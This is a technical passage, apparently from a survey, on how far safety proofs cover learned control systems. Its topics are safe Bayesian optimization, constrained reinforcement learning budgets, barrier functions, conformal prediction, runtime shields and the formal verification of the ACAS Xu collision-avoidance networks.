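The norm here is the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm*. A typical kernel is a smooth bump when plotted against distance, and other functions can be built by adding bumps of different heights at different places. If the kernel equals 1 at distance zero, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. The sum of two far-apart bumps of heights 3 and 4 has norm 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Building a sharp drop from wide bumps takes tall positive and negative bumps that nearly cancel. The norm is therefore large for functions that are tall or that change quickly compared with the width of the kernel.

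The norm depends on the kernel as well as the machine. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norm of the sine wave sin 2π*x* under three common kernels as 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. An engineer may know how hard a motor can push or how fast a joint can turn, but nothing in that experience corresponds to this norm.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Trials do not supply one either. Even without noise, the norm of the smoothest curve through the measured points is only a lower bound, because the true function may have a spike between them. Choosing a very large *B* for safety can leave SafeOpt stuck at its starting point, and it is unclear how large *B* would have to be.

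### The constant 2

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the *β* from the proof with a heuristic. Berkenkamp's group used a constant value of 2, and other groups used 3 or 4. The 2015 paper does not report the value used in its experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from the paper's description that it was also a heuristic. In the worked example above, setting *β* to 2 amounts to assuming a norm between about 1.0 and 1.7.

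The theorem no longer applies when a constant replaces the formula. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeated this point for control engineers, among whom SafeOpt is popular. The remaining support for calling the method "safe" was the empirical claim that it had worked on the machines where people had tried it.

To find out whether the loss mattered in practice, the 2024 study generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10. The researchers first tested the band alone. They drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each function and checked whether a band with *β* = 2 contained the whole function. The band failed for 27% of the data sets on average, and the failure rate varied widely between functions. This was a harsh test, because the data covered only a quarter of the range checked.

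They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function. They set the threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe, and chose *δ* = 0.01 for the versions with a proved *β*. In the table, a final performance of 0% is the threshold and 100% is the function's true maximum.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, for the worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
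|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proved *β*, *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proved *β*, *B* = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proved *β*, *B* = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The theorem limits the failure rate to at most 1% for each function that meets its assumptions, so the column for the worst function is the one to compare with it. With *B* = 2.5, the failure rate averages 0.86% across functions, but an engineer whose machine resembled the worst function would have had an unsafe trial in more than one run in eight.

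The experiment shows that the heuristic can fail badly, but not how often it fails on real machines. The researchers chose the norm of 10, and a real controller's performance function might have a norm small enough for a *β* of 2 to suffice. An engineer cannot check this in advance. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge the successes on hardware, and conclude that SafeOpt in practice produces "cautious" behaviour and does not enforce a hard safety limit.

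### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to compute *β* from the newer formula, which Fiedler and colleagues do in a version they call Real-*β*-SafeOpt. This restores the theorem, but 30% of the runs in the table could not start even with the correct *B*. The engineer must still supply *B* and a kernel that fits the function. When the researchers set the kernel's length scale (the width of its bump) four times too large, unsafe trials occurred again.

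Their second proposal, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety argument. The engineer supplies *L* and a limit *E* on the measurement noise. After a trial at *x* with measured performance *y*, LoSBO adds every setting *x*′ for which

*y* − *E* − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

The proof takes two lines. The true performance at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and it can fall by at most *L* times the distance from *x* to *x*′. With *y* = 5, *h* = 3, *E* = 0.2 and *L* = 4, all settings within 0.45 of *x* are safe. This worst-case guarantee is stronger than the original theorem. The Gaussian process still helps to choose the next trial, but a poor model can now only waste trials, so the engineer can use *β* = 2 or any other value. In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe trials, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance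 of 90.9%.

The method no longer has a proof that the search will eventually find the best reachable setting, and it depends entirely on *L* and *E*. In the experiments, the researchers obtained *L* by measuring the steepness of the artificial function and adding 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown machine. They suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. In their example, a system multiplies its error by a factor *a* at every step. At *a* = 0.9999 the error dies out, and at 1.0001 it grows exponentially. Performance can therefore be steepest at the edge of the safe region, and a valid *L* may be so large that LoSBO can take only tiny steps. Still, engineers have long worked with limits on slopes and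 noise, and can at least argue about whether a given value is plausible.

The third approach is to estimate the norm during the trials. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that fit the data so far and computes their norms. If the average norm of such functions is at least as large as the true norm, the method gives an upper bound on the true norm that holds with a stated probability. The paper notes that one can construct functions for which this assumption fails, and it leaves a proof of safety to later work.

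The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues has a safety proof, which assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The chance of a safe run is then at least (1 − *γ*)(1 − *δ*), where *γ* is the allowed chance of underestimating the norm and *δ* is the allowed chance of failure when the norm is not underestimated. With their values of *γ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01, this is 0.891, so the permitted failure rate rises from 1% to almost 11%. The bound itself holds only with 99% confidence. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. But the researchers built those functions from random bumps, much like the random functions inside the method, so the test is weak evidence about real machines. The method also improved the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe. Tokmak and colleagues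 concede that an unknown machine is fixed, not a random draw, so their assumption brings in a prior belief about which functions are likely.

The method that Wenzel and colleagues published in May 2026 has a firmer mathematical basis. The norm of the smoothest curve through the data rises as the points get denser, and for many kernels theory describes how the norm approaches its limit, so one can estimate that limit by extrapolation. But the method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, with up to 6,561 points for a function of two variables, and every point must be safe to measure. It therefore suits functions that a computer can evaluate offline, such as a slow control law that an engineer wants to replace with a fast approximation, but not trials on a real machine, where most of the grid may be unsafe.

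### Nine years without the constant

SafeOpt appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2015, and the full critique came out nine years later, in 2024. Rohrs had challenged the adaptive control proofs much sooner after they appeared. Fiedler and colleagues could list the constants paper by paper because nobody had hidden the substitution in SafeOpt. Sebastian Trimpe, one of the critics, had co-written a 2021 paper that used the constant 3.

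Part of the explanation is that the published formula was unusable. Fiedler and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that people may have turned to heuristics because its constants were large and an improved version from 2017 was difficult to evaluate. The ingredients of a practical formula were already in the 2012 thesis, but machine learning researchers seldom used them. An easily computed formula appeared in 2021, but it still required *B*.

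The assumption that the norm is at most *B* also looked routine. In much of the theory of kernel methods, the norm appears only in the analysis. A theorem may show that an algorithm learns at a certain rate if the norm is finite, but the algorithm never uses the norm's value. SafeOpt, however, needs *B* as an input. A reviewer used to the other kind of theorem could easily mistake the assumption for a harmless technical condition. The proof and the reports of successful experiments were both correct, but the experiments used a different algorithm from the one in the proof.

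Experiments were also likely to succeed even when the confidence band was invalid. If a real machine behaved like the average function in the 2024 study, a team that ran SafeOpt ten times with *β* = 2 would have had a 67% chance of seeing no unsafe trials. A shared set of test problems might have exposed the failures sooner, but Stenger and colleagues report that the field still lacks standard benchmarks.

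Some researchers in learning-based control had warned about the norm as early as 2019, though not in connection with SafeOpt. Since the critique, new papers have continued to assume that the engineer knows the norm or an upper bound on it. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) requires an upper bound, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the norm itself is known. Both papers state the assumption openly, but an engineer using either method still has to find the number.

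## Safe reinforcement learning and learned safety certificates

Bayesian optimization tunes a handful of settings in a few dozen trials. *Reinforcement learning* trains a whole controller, called a *policy*, by letting it act millions of times, usually in a simulator, and rewarding good results. The policy is often a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. It has to try actions to learn their effects, so it also tries bad ones. Researchers in *safe reinforcement learning* try to limit the harm during training, after it, or both.

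Engineers in robust control call a system safe if they can name a set *C* of acceptable states and prove that the system never leaves it:

if *x*(0) ∈ *C*, then *x*(*t*) ∈ *C* for all *t* ≥ 0 and for every disturbance within the stated bound.

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses a different definition, the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the system produces a reward *r* and a cost *c*, and the cost is often 1 if the step was unsafe and 0 if it was not. The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

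E[ *c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ₋₁ ] ≤ *d*,

where *n* is the number of steps in an episode and *d* is a budget. This is the bound on an average that Brunke and colleagues place at their lowest safety level.

### A budget of 25 unsafe steps

The usual test bed is Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. OpenAI's release note, *Safety Gym* (2019), presents it as a way to measure progress towards agents that "respect safety constraints while training". The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), used episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a cost limit of 25.

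Suppose a policy is safe in nine episodes out of ten and unsafe for 250 steps in the tenth. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25, so it meets the budget exactly. A policy that is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode also meets it, as does one that spends an entire episode in a hazard once in 40 episodes. All three are equally safe by this formula. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) objected to this in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* and proposed measuring how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

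Limiting the average is sensible for some costs. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. They argue that a positive cost budget makes no sense when a single violation means a collision with a person.

The averaging is explicit in the formula, and Ray and colleagues mentioned stricter alternatives, such as a limit on the probability of a high total cost. They left the budget to the designer and chose 25 for their own experiments, but the number became a convention. *SGPC* (November 2026) still uses 25 as its default and tests 15 and 5 as tighter limits. Other recent papers open by criticizing the average. *SteinGate* (2026) points out that a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs, and *BCPPO* (2026) describes a policy with no cost in 95% of runs and a large cost in the rest. With a budget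 of 25, that policy could be unsafe for 500 steps in one episode out of twenty and still meet the limit.

### What constrained policy optimization proved

Reinforcement learning improves a policy in small updates. To keep each new policy's expected amount of unsafe behavior under a set limit, the algorithm has to predict that amount before the policy runs, using data from the current one. The prediction is slightly wrong because the new policy will visit different states.

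Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved an upper limit on this error that depends on how much the two policies differ in their choice of actions. If the first policy is within the budget and every update keeps the predicted cost plus this limit below *d*, then every later policy is also within the budget and the expected reward never falls. The guarantee still concerns expected cost, but it covers all of training.

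The guaranteed update takes steps that are too small to be practical. Achiam and colleagues therefore removed the error term and instead capped the average difference between the old and new policies at a fixed value *δ*. For this version they proved that

expected cost of the new policy ≤ *d* + √(2*δ*) × *γε*/(1 − *γ*)².

The *discount factor* *γ* is slightly below 1 and gives less weight to costs further in the future. The quantity *ε* is the largest change in expected future cost that a single step under the new policy causes in any state.

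With *δ* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.99, the permitted overshoot is 1,400 × *ε*, or 140 if *ε* is 0.1. But when each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − *γ*) = 100. In this case the theorem is correct but gives the engineer no information, because it permits more cost than is possible.

The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues ran is a further approximation. It uses linear estimates of the reward and the cost and a quadratic estimate of the measure of difference, all computed from a limited sample of runs. It then checks the constraint against the same sampled estimates. The theorem does not cover the errors these steps introduce. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge the errors, and they add a safety margin based on a learned predictor of failure and a recovery step for policies that exceed the budget. Their abstract promises "near-constraint satisfaction". In the simpler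 experimental tasks, the cost followed the limit almost exactly.

Two years later, Ray and colleagues found that the method failed to meet its constraint in nearly all the Safety Gym tasks. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, and the later one states that its result contradicts the earlier one. On a scale where an algorithm with no constraint scores 1 for violations, constrained policy optimization scored 0.59. Two *Lagrangian* methods, which raise a penalty on cost when average cost is above the budget and lower it when it is below, scored about 0.02 and 0.03. They kept to the budget far better, even though they have no guarantee for individual updates. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to constrained policy optimization, because Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor. They also inferred that their tasks were harder than the 2017 ones.

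### Violation rates in 2025 and 2026

Most papers report only the average cost, so a reader cannot tell how bad the worst episodes were. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost over all of them and over the ten worst. They used Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, and kept the budget of 25. OQ-SAC in the table is their own method, which penalizes high predicted costs instead of the average.

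| Method | Task | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Reach goals among hazards | 47 | 110 |
| Constrained policy optimization | Reach goals among hazards | 19 | 139 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Same, with more hazards | 51 | 455 |
| OQ-SAC | Push a box among hazards | 20 | 204 |
| OQ-SAC | Run below a speed limit (HalfCheetah) | 0 | 0 |

Constrained policy optimization met the budget on average in the first task, but its worst episodes exceeded five times the budget, and it earned about a ninth as much reward as the better-performing methods. No method kept its worst episodes within the budget in any navigation task. The running tasks were easier, and OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in every training run on three of the four. Simpler methods did so on some of them. The figures are rough, because most come from three or fewer training runs, each a tenth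 as long as the 2019 runs for comparable robots.

Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero and counted the episodes without a violation. In one of the speed-limit tasks, several of the eleven methods they compared reached 100%. In a navigation task with many hazards, the share ranged from 15% to 88%, and the method that reached 88% had a negative reward. Their own method completed 68% of episodes without a violation while making useful progress on the task. They recommend adding separate safeguards when deploying such a policy.

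These figures compare algorithms and do not predict accidents. A hazard in Safety Gym is a circle on the floor that the robot can drive through unharmed. Still, a method that enters the circle in a third of its episodes falls far short of the kind of safety that robust control provides, even in a simulator its designers control completely.

### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have a tool for proving that a system never leaves its safe set, the *control barrier function*. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it for systems of the form d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. The engineer looks for a smooth function *h* that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if in every state at least one permitted command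 satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)),

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. A simple choice is *α*(*h*) = *ah*, with *a* a positive constant. The safety margin *h* may then shrink, but only at a rate proportional to its own size, so

*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) × e^(−*at*).

The right-hand side never becomes negative. This gives a worst-case guarantee that a system stays in the safe set forever if it starts there and always receives a command that meets the condition.

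The braking car from the first section shows how it works. Let *p* be the gap to a stationary obstacle, *v* the speed and *u* the braking, which can reach 6 m/s². For now, the brakes act at once. The obvious candidate, *h* = *p* − 2, fails, because the gap shrinks at speed *v* whatever the brakes are doing at that moment. The function has to include the stopping distance:

*h* = *p* − 2 − *v*²/12.

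The rate of change of *h* is −*v*(1 − *u*/6). With *a* = 1 per second, the condition becomes *u* ≥ 6 × (1 − *h*/*v*). At 20 m/s and a gap of 50 metres, *h* is 14.7 metres and the car must brake at 1.6 m/s² or more. When *h* reaches zero, the car must brake at the full 6 m/s², and *h* then stays at zero until the car stops 2 metres from the obstacle.

A *safety filter* applies this condition to any controller, including a learned one. At each moment, it replaces the controller's proposed command with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. In the example, it leaves a proposal of 3 m/s² unchanged and raises a proposal of 1 m/s² to 1.6 m/s². For systems of this form, the condition is linear in *u*, so a computer can find the nearest command in real time.

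Like the earlier stopping-distance proof, this proof does not apply on a wet road. Finding *h* is also hard for complicated machines. The car's *h* took one line of school physics, but nobody can write such a formula for a walking robot with 30 state variables. Many researchers now train a neural network to serve as *h* instead.

### When a network replaces the formula

The training program samples many states and penalizes the network wherever it breaks one of three rules: *h* must be positive in states labelled safe, be negative in states labelled unsafe, and satisfy the condition on its rate of change. When the penalty reaches zero, the rules hold at the sampled states. But the proof is valid only if they hold at every state in the region, because a trajectory can leave the safe set through a small gap between samples. Without further work, "certified safe" is an empirical claim based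 on the sampled states.

An engineer can show that the condition also holds between samples if it holds with enough margin at each sample and a known Lipschitz constant limits how fast it can change, as in the Bayesian optimization method LoSBO. But a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the car's two variables and 10²⁴ for a drone with twelve. Alternatively, an automated verifier can try to prove the condition for the whole region. If it finds a state where the condition fails, the engineer adds that state to the training data and trains the network again. If a sound verifier succeeds, the network has the same worst-case guarantee as a formula written by hand. The guarantee still covers only the model of the machine, and verification becomes very slow for large networks and many variables.

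Sometimes there is no model either. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) describes training three networks together: a policy, a model of a random environment and a barrier function *B* for that model. *B* must never be negative, must be at most *η* where the system starts and at least 1 in unsafe states, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. A standard theorem of probability then limits the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state to *η*, so if *B* starts at 0.05, the chance is at most 5%.

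This guarantee is far stronger than an expected-cost budget because it covers every step of a run. But the theorem applies to the learned model, and training enforces its conditions only on samples from that model. Wang and colleagues say they cannot give a deterministic guarantee. They also assume smooth motion, which excludes collisions and other contact, and therefore the Safety Gym tasks.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists the validity of learned certificates as an unsolved problem for Lyapunov functions, which certify stability and are closely related to barrier functions. The open question is whether a certificate remains valid when a network only approximates it and when the system meets conditions that differ from the training data.

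### Conformal prediction and feedback

*Conformal prediction* turns a set of test runs into a probabilistic guarantee without assuming anything about how the network works. Suppose a network estimates the gap to an obstacle from camera images. The engineer makes 99 calibration runs and records the largest overestimate of the gap in each run, in metres. If the 95th smallest of these values is 1.8, then in the next run the overestimate will stay at or below 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 95%. The engineer can subtract 1.8 metres from every estimate and give the result to the safety filter.

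The proof is by counting. If the scores of all 100 runs, including the new one, are equally likely to fall in any order, the new score has a 95 in 100 chance of being among the 95 smallest. In general, the engineer takes the *k*-th smallest of *n* scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*) rounded up, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − *δ*. Since *k* cannot exceed *n*, a failure rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 runs and one in a billion requires about a billion, so conformal prediction, like ordinary testing, needs a very large number of runs to guarantee a very low failure rate. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the true figure for one particular set of 99 runs might be 92%.

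The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the joint probability of the runs doesn't depend on their order. Independent runs under identical conditions satisfy this. Within a run, each gap depends on the previous one, so successive moments are not exchangeable and the engineer has to score whole runs.

Feedback can break the assumption. The engineer calibrates with the old controller and then subtracts 1.8 metres, which makes the car brake earlier and spend more time far from the obstacle. If the network is less accurate at long range, its errors grow, and the new runs no longer resemble the calibration runs. Other drivers may also react to the earlier braking. Recalibrating gives a new margin, which changes the driving again. The guarantee holds if the engineer fixes the controller and its margin, then tests on fresh runs from the same roads whether the margin is large enough.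 Adaptive versions of the method avoid the assumption by widening the margin after each error and narrowing it otherwise, but they control only the average error rate over the long run.

The method can also mislead when applied to a learned barrier function. If the engineer scores randomly drawn states, the guarantee may be that the barrier condition holds at a new random state with 99% probability. That does not cover a whole trajectory, which visits thousands of states that are not drawn at random. A policy that earns more reward by driving close to obstacles will keep returning to the edge of the safe set, where a failure of the condition matters most.

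### Shields, filters and backup controllers

Engineers can also leave the learned policy unverified and put a formally verified component between it and the machine. The safety guarantee then holds whatever the policy does, because the proof covers every command the policy could issue.

A safety filter with a valid barrier function is one design of this kind. A *shield* is the equivalent for systems with a finite number of states. An algorithm uses a model of the system and a formal safety rule to work out in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield blocks them. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system and a simple, verified controller serves as a backup. A decision module switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. NASA used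 a similar arrangement on the F-15.

Safety filtering need not make the policy worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter eventually reaches the same performance as training directly under hard safety constraints, though only under certain assumptions.

A shield or filter needs a model accurate enough to identify dangerous actions, but engineers often use reinforcement learning because they lack such a model. Guerrier and colleagues describe robust and adaptive barrier functions that tolerate some model error, but the engineer must know how large that error can be. The filter must also always have a safe command available, but there may be no permitted command that satisfies the safety condition. Kushwaha and Biron list this as an open problem, along with the possibility that the machine gets stuck in a safe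 place and never finishes its task.

The measurements have to be accurate too. The car's filter computes *h* from the measured gap, so if the camera network misses the obstacle, the computed *h* is too large and the filter lets the car accelerate.

Finally, the decision module must switch early enough for the backup to act. Suppose that the module checks the car every 0.1 seconds and that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. At 20 m/s, the car needs 33.3 metres to brake, plus the 2-metre gap, or 35.3 metres in total. But in the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for the full 0.3 seconds before the brakes act. The car covers 6.1 metres in that time and reaches 20.9 m/s, from which it needs 36.4 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch while the car is still at least 44.5 metres from the obstacle. If it waits until 35.3 metres, the car hits the obstacle in this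 worst case, even though the backup controller works exactly as its designers proved. An aircraft in flight cannot brake to a safe state as a car can, so its backup must be able to keep it flying, and must take over while there is still enough height and speed to recover.

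## The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

After a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last resort for preventing them. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one gets too close. Large passenger aircraft must carry it. It uses a large set of rules about the geometry of the two flight paths, which engineers have tested in simulated encounters. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that TCAS has prevented many collisions, but not all. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

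TCAS's successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of scores. It treats an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the aircraft move in short steps and may climb, descend or turn with estimated probabilities. The model assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and a small penalty to an alert. For every combination of positions and speeds on a grid, a computer calculates in advance a score for each possible *advisory*, or piece of advice to the pilot. The score reflects the expected penalty from everything that could follow. In flight, the system looks up the scores and issues the best advisory.

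This method does not rule out collisions. It minimizes an average penalty, so it may allow a rare collision if preventing it would take too many extra alerts. There are also collisions that no system could prevent, such as when two aircraft meet head-on and are already too close to avoid each other.

### Checking the airliner table against a proof

With FAA funding, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues studied ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which gives only vertical advice, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove which positions and speeds are safe for each advisory, meaning that following it keeps the aircraft apart. The proof guarantees separation, even in the worst case, for any system that issues its advisories only from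 these "safe regions". It assumes perfect measurements, another aircraft that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and a pilot who does not turn and who follows the advice within a stated delay.

They then compared the regions with the real table at all 648.6 billion grid points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was outside its safe region although the proof covered another available advisory. The other 97.7% were not all safe, because they included points where no advisory was provably safe. Many of the counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X would have corrected its advice a few seconds later. When the 2016 version of the analysis allowed for one such correction, the count fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how the pilot responds.

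Some of the advisories created a danger. In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second towards another that is 4,000 feet ahead, 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second, so they pass after 22 seconds. Without an advisory, the first aircraft would pass about 1,000 feet above the second. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining another 155 feet, the intruder descends 1,111 feet, and they pass with 67 feet between them. The main cause was a poor estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers began to improve.

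Jeannin and colleagues called the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because they had checked only the grid points and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer objected that earlier analyses had put "severe restrictions" on how the intruder could fly. They instead modelled the encounter as a game between two aircraft.

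### Replacing a table with 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also give five horizontal advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The grid has 120 million points with five scores each, which take up over 2 GB. Because certifying new flight computers is slow and expensive, it helps if the system can run on older ones. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that this required a version under 120 MB.

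Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, penalizing errors more heavily when they could change which advisory scored best. The network took up 2.4 MB, and its advisory differed from the table's at 2% of the grid points. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0155% with the table and 0.0127% with the network. They suggest that the network did better because its scores vary smoothly, while the table's jump from one grid point to the next.

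But the network was 50 times slower than the table, so the team divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. The first set was less safe than the table. One reason was that a penalty in the table made some scores jump suddenly, and a continuous function fits such jumps badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to apply it to the networks' output. They retrained the networks to account for adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight. They tested each version in 10 million encounters, using an updated table.

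| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters in which the advice reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1,846 | 4.75% |
| With the penalty applied by formula | 1,564 | 4.35% |
| Final version | 1,451 | 3.14% |

The networks' final advantage of 21 fewer near-collisions in 10 million encounters may be due to chance, but by this measure they were at least about as safe as the table. The safety claim for both was an estimate of average risk from simulations, and the table had no worst-case guarantee to begin with.

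Engineers lost the ability to check every decision. The table treats each state as the nearest grid point, so a computer can test a rule about single decisions by checking every entry. A network can give a different answer at any of the infinitely many states between the grid points. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in all these states, and proposed formal verification.

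### How Reluplex searches a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier for this purpose. Each unit in the networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative, an operation called a *ReLU*. Once each unit is fixed as "on" (passing a positive number) or "off", the network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can then determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try one by one.

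Reluplex delays choosing which units are "on" and which are "off". It treats the number entering a unit and the number leaving it as separate variables, allows them to be inconsistent temporarily, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

Suppose Reluplex is checking whether a tiny network with output max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) can output 0.5 or more when *x* lies between 0 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero, then raises the network's output to 0.5 by raising the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too, which makes *x* 0.5. The second unit's input is now −0.5, so its output of zero is already correct. Reluplex has found an example, *x* = 0.5, without splitting.

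Suppose the question is whether the output can exceed 1. The first unit can pass on at most 1, and the second never receives a positive number, so it is always off. These limits alone show that no input can make the output exceed 1. Once Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the units in the ACAS Xu networks, similar reasoning often settled the rest. The networks' small size also helped. The developers had divided the original network to save computing time, and Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) noted in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that this also made verification easier.

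To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for every input in the range. Katz and colleagues proved the method sound for exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they stated that its soundness was therefore not guaranteed.

### Ten properties and their results

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
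|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all |
| 4. The same if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | 42 | Held on all |
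| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Held |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |
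| 9. A nearby intruder produces a strong left turn even if the last advice was a weak right turn | 1 | Held |
| 10. For a distant intruder, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

Proving property 1 on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and proving property 6 on a single network took 50. The proofs were an advance, since earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Subject to the reservation about floating-point arithmetic, they also guaranteed the properties for every input in a continuous range, which simulation could not do.

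After property 2 failed on 35 networks, the team judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. This explanation is plausible, and steady instructions are easier to follow than changing ones. But if the networks can break a property without harm, proving it on the one remaining network adds little assurance. The failure of property 8 was a real error, in which the network's output did not match the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the team planned to retrain the network.

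The properties also cover small parts of the input range, and six of them each concern only one of the 45 networks. Property 3, for instance, applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and almost nose to nose, with one flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. At those speeds they come within 500 feet of each other in 0.67 seconds or less. A strong turn moves an aircraft about 12 feet sideways in that time. If they are at the same height, a near mid-air collision follows whatever the network advises, even though property 3 held on all 42 networks.

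### Why good single decisions do not keep aircraft apart

All ten are *open-loop properties*, which describe a network's output for a given input at one moment. Staying apart is a *closed-loop property* because it depends on how the aircraft moves in response, what the network advises a second later from the new position, and so on until the encounter ends.

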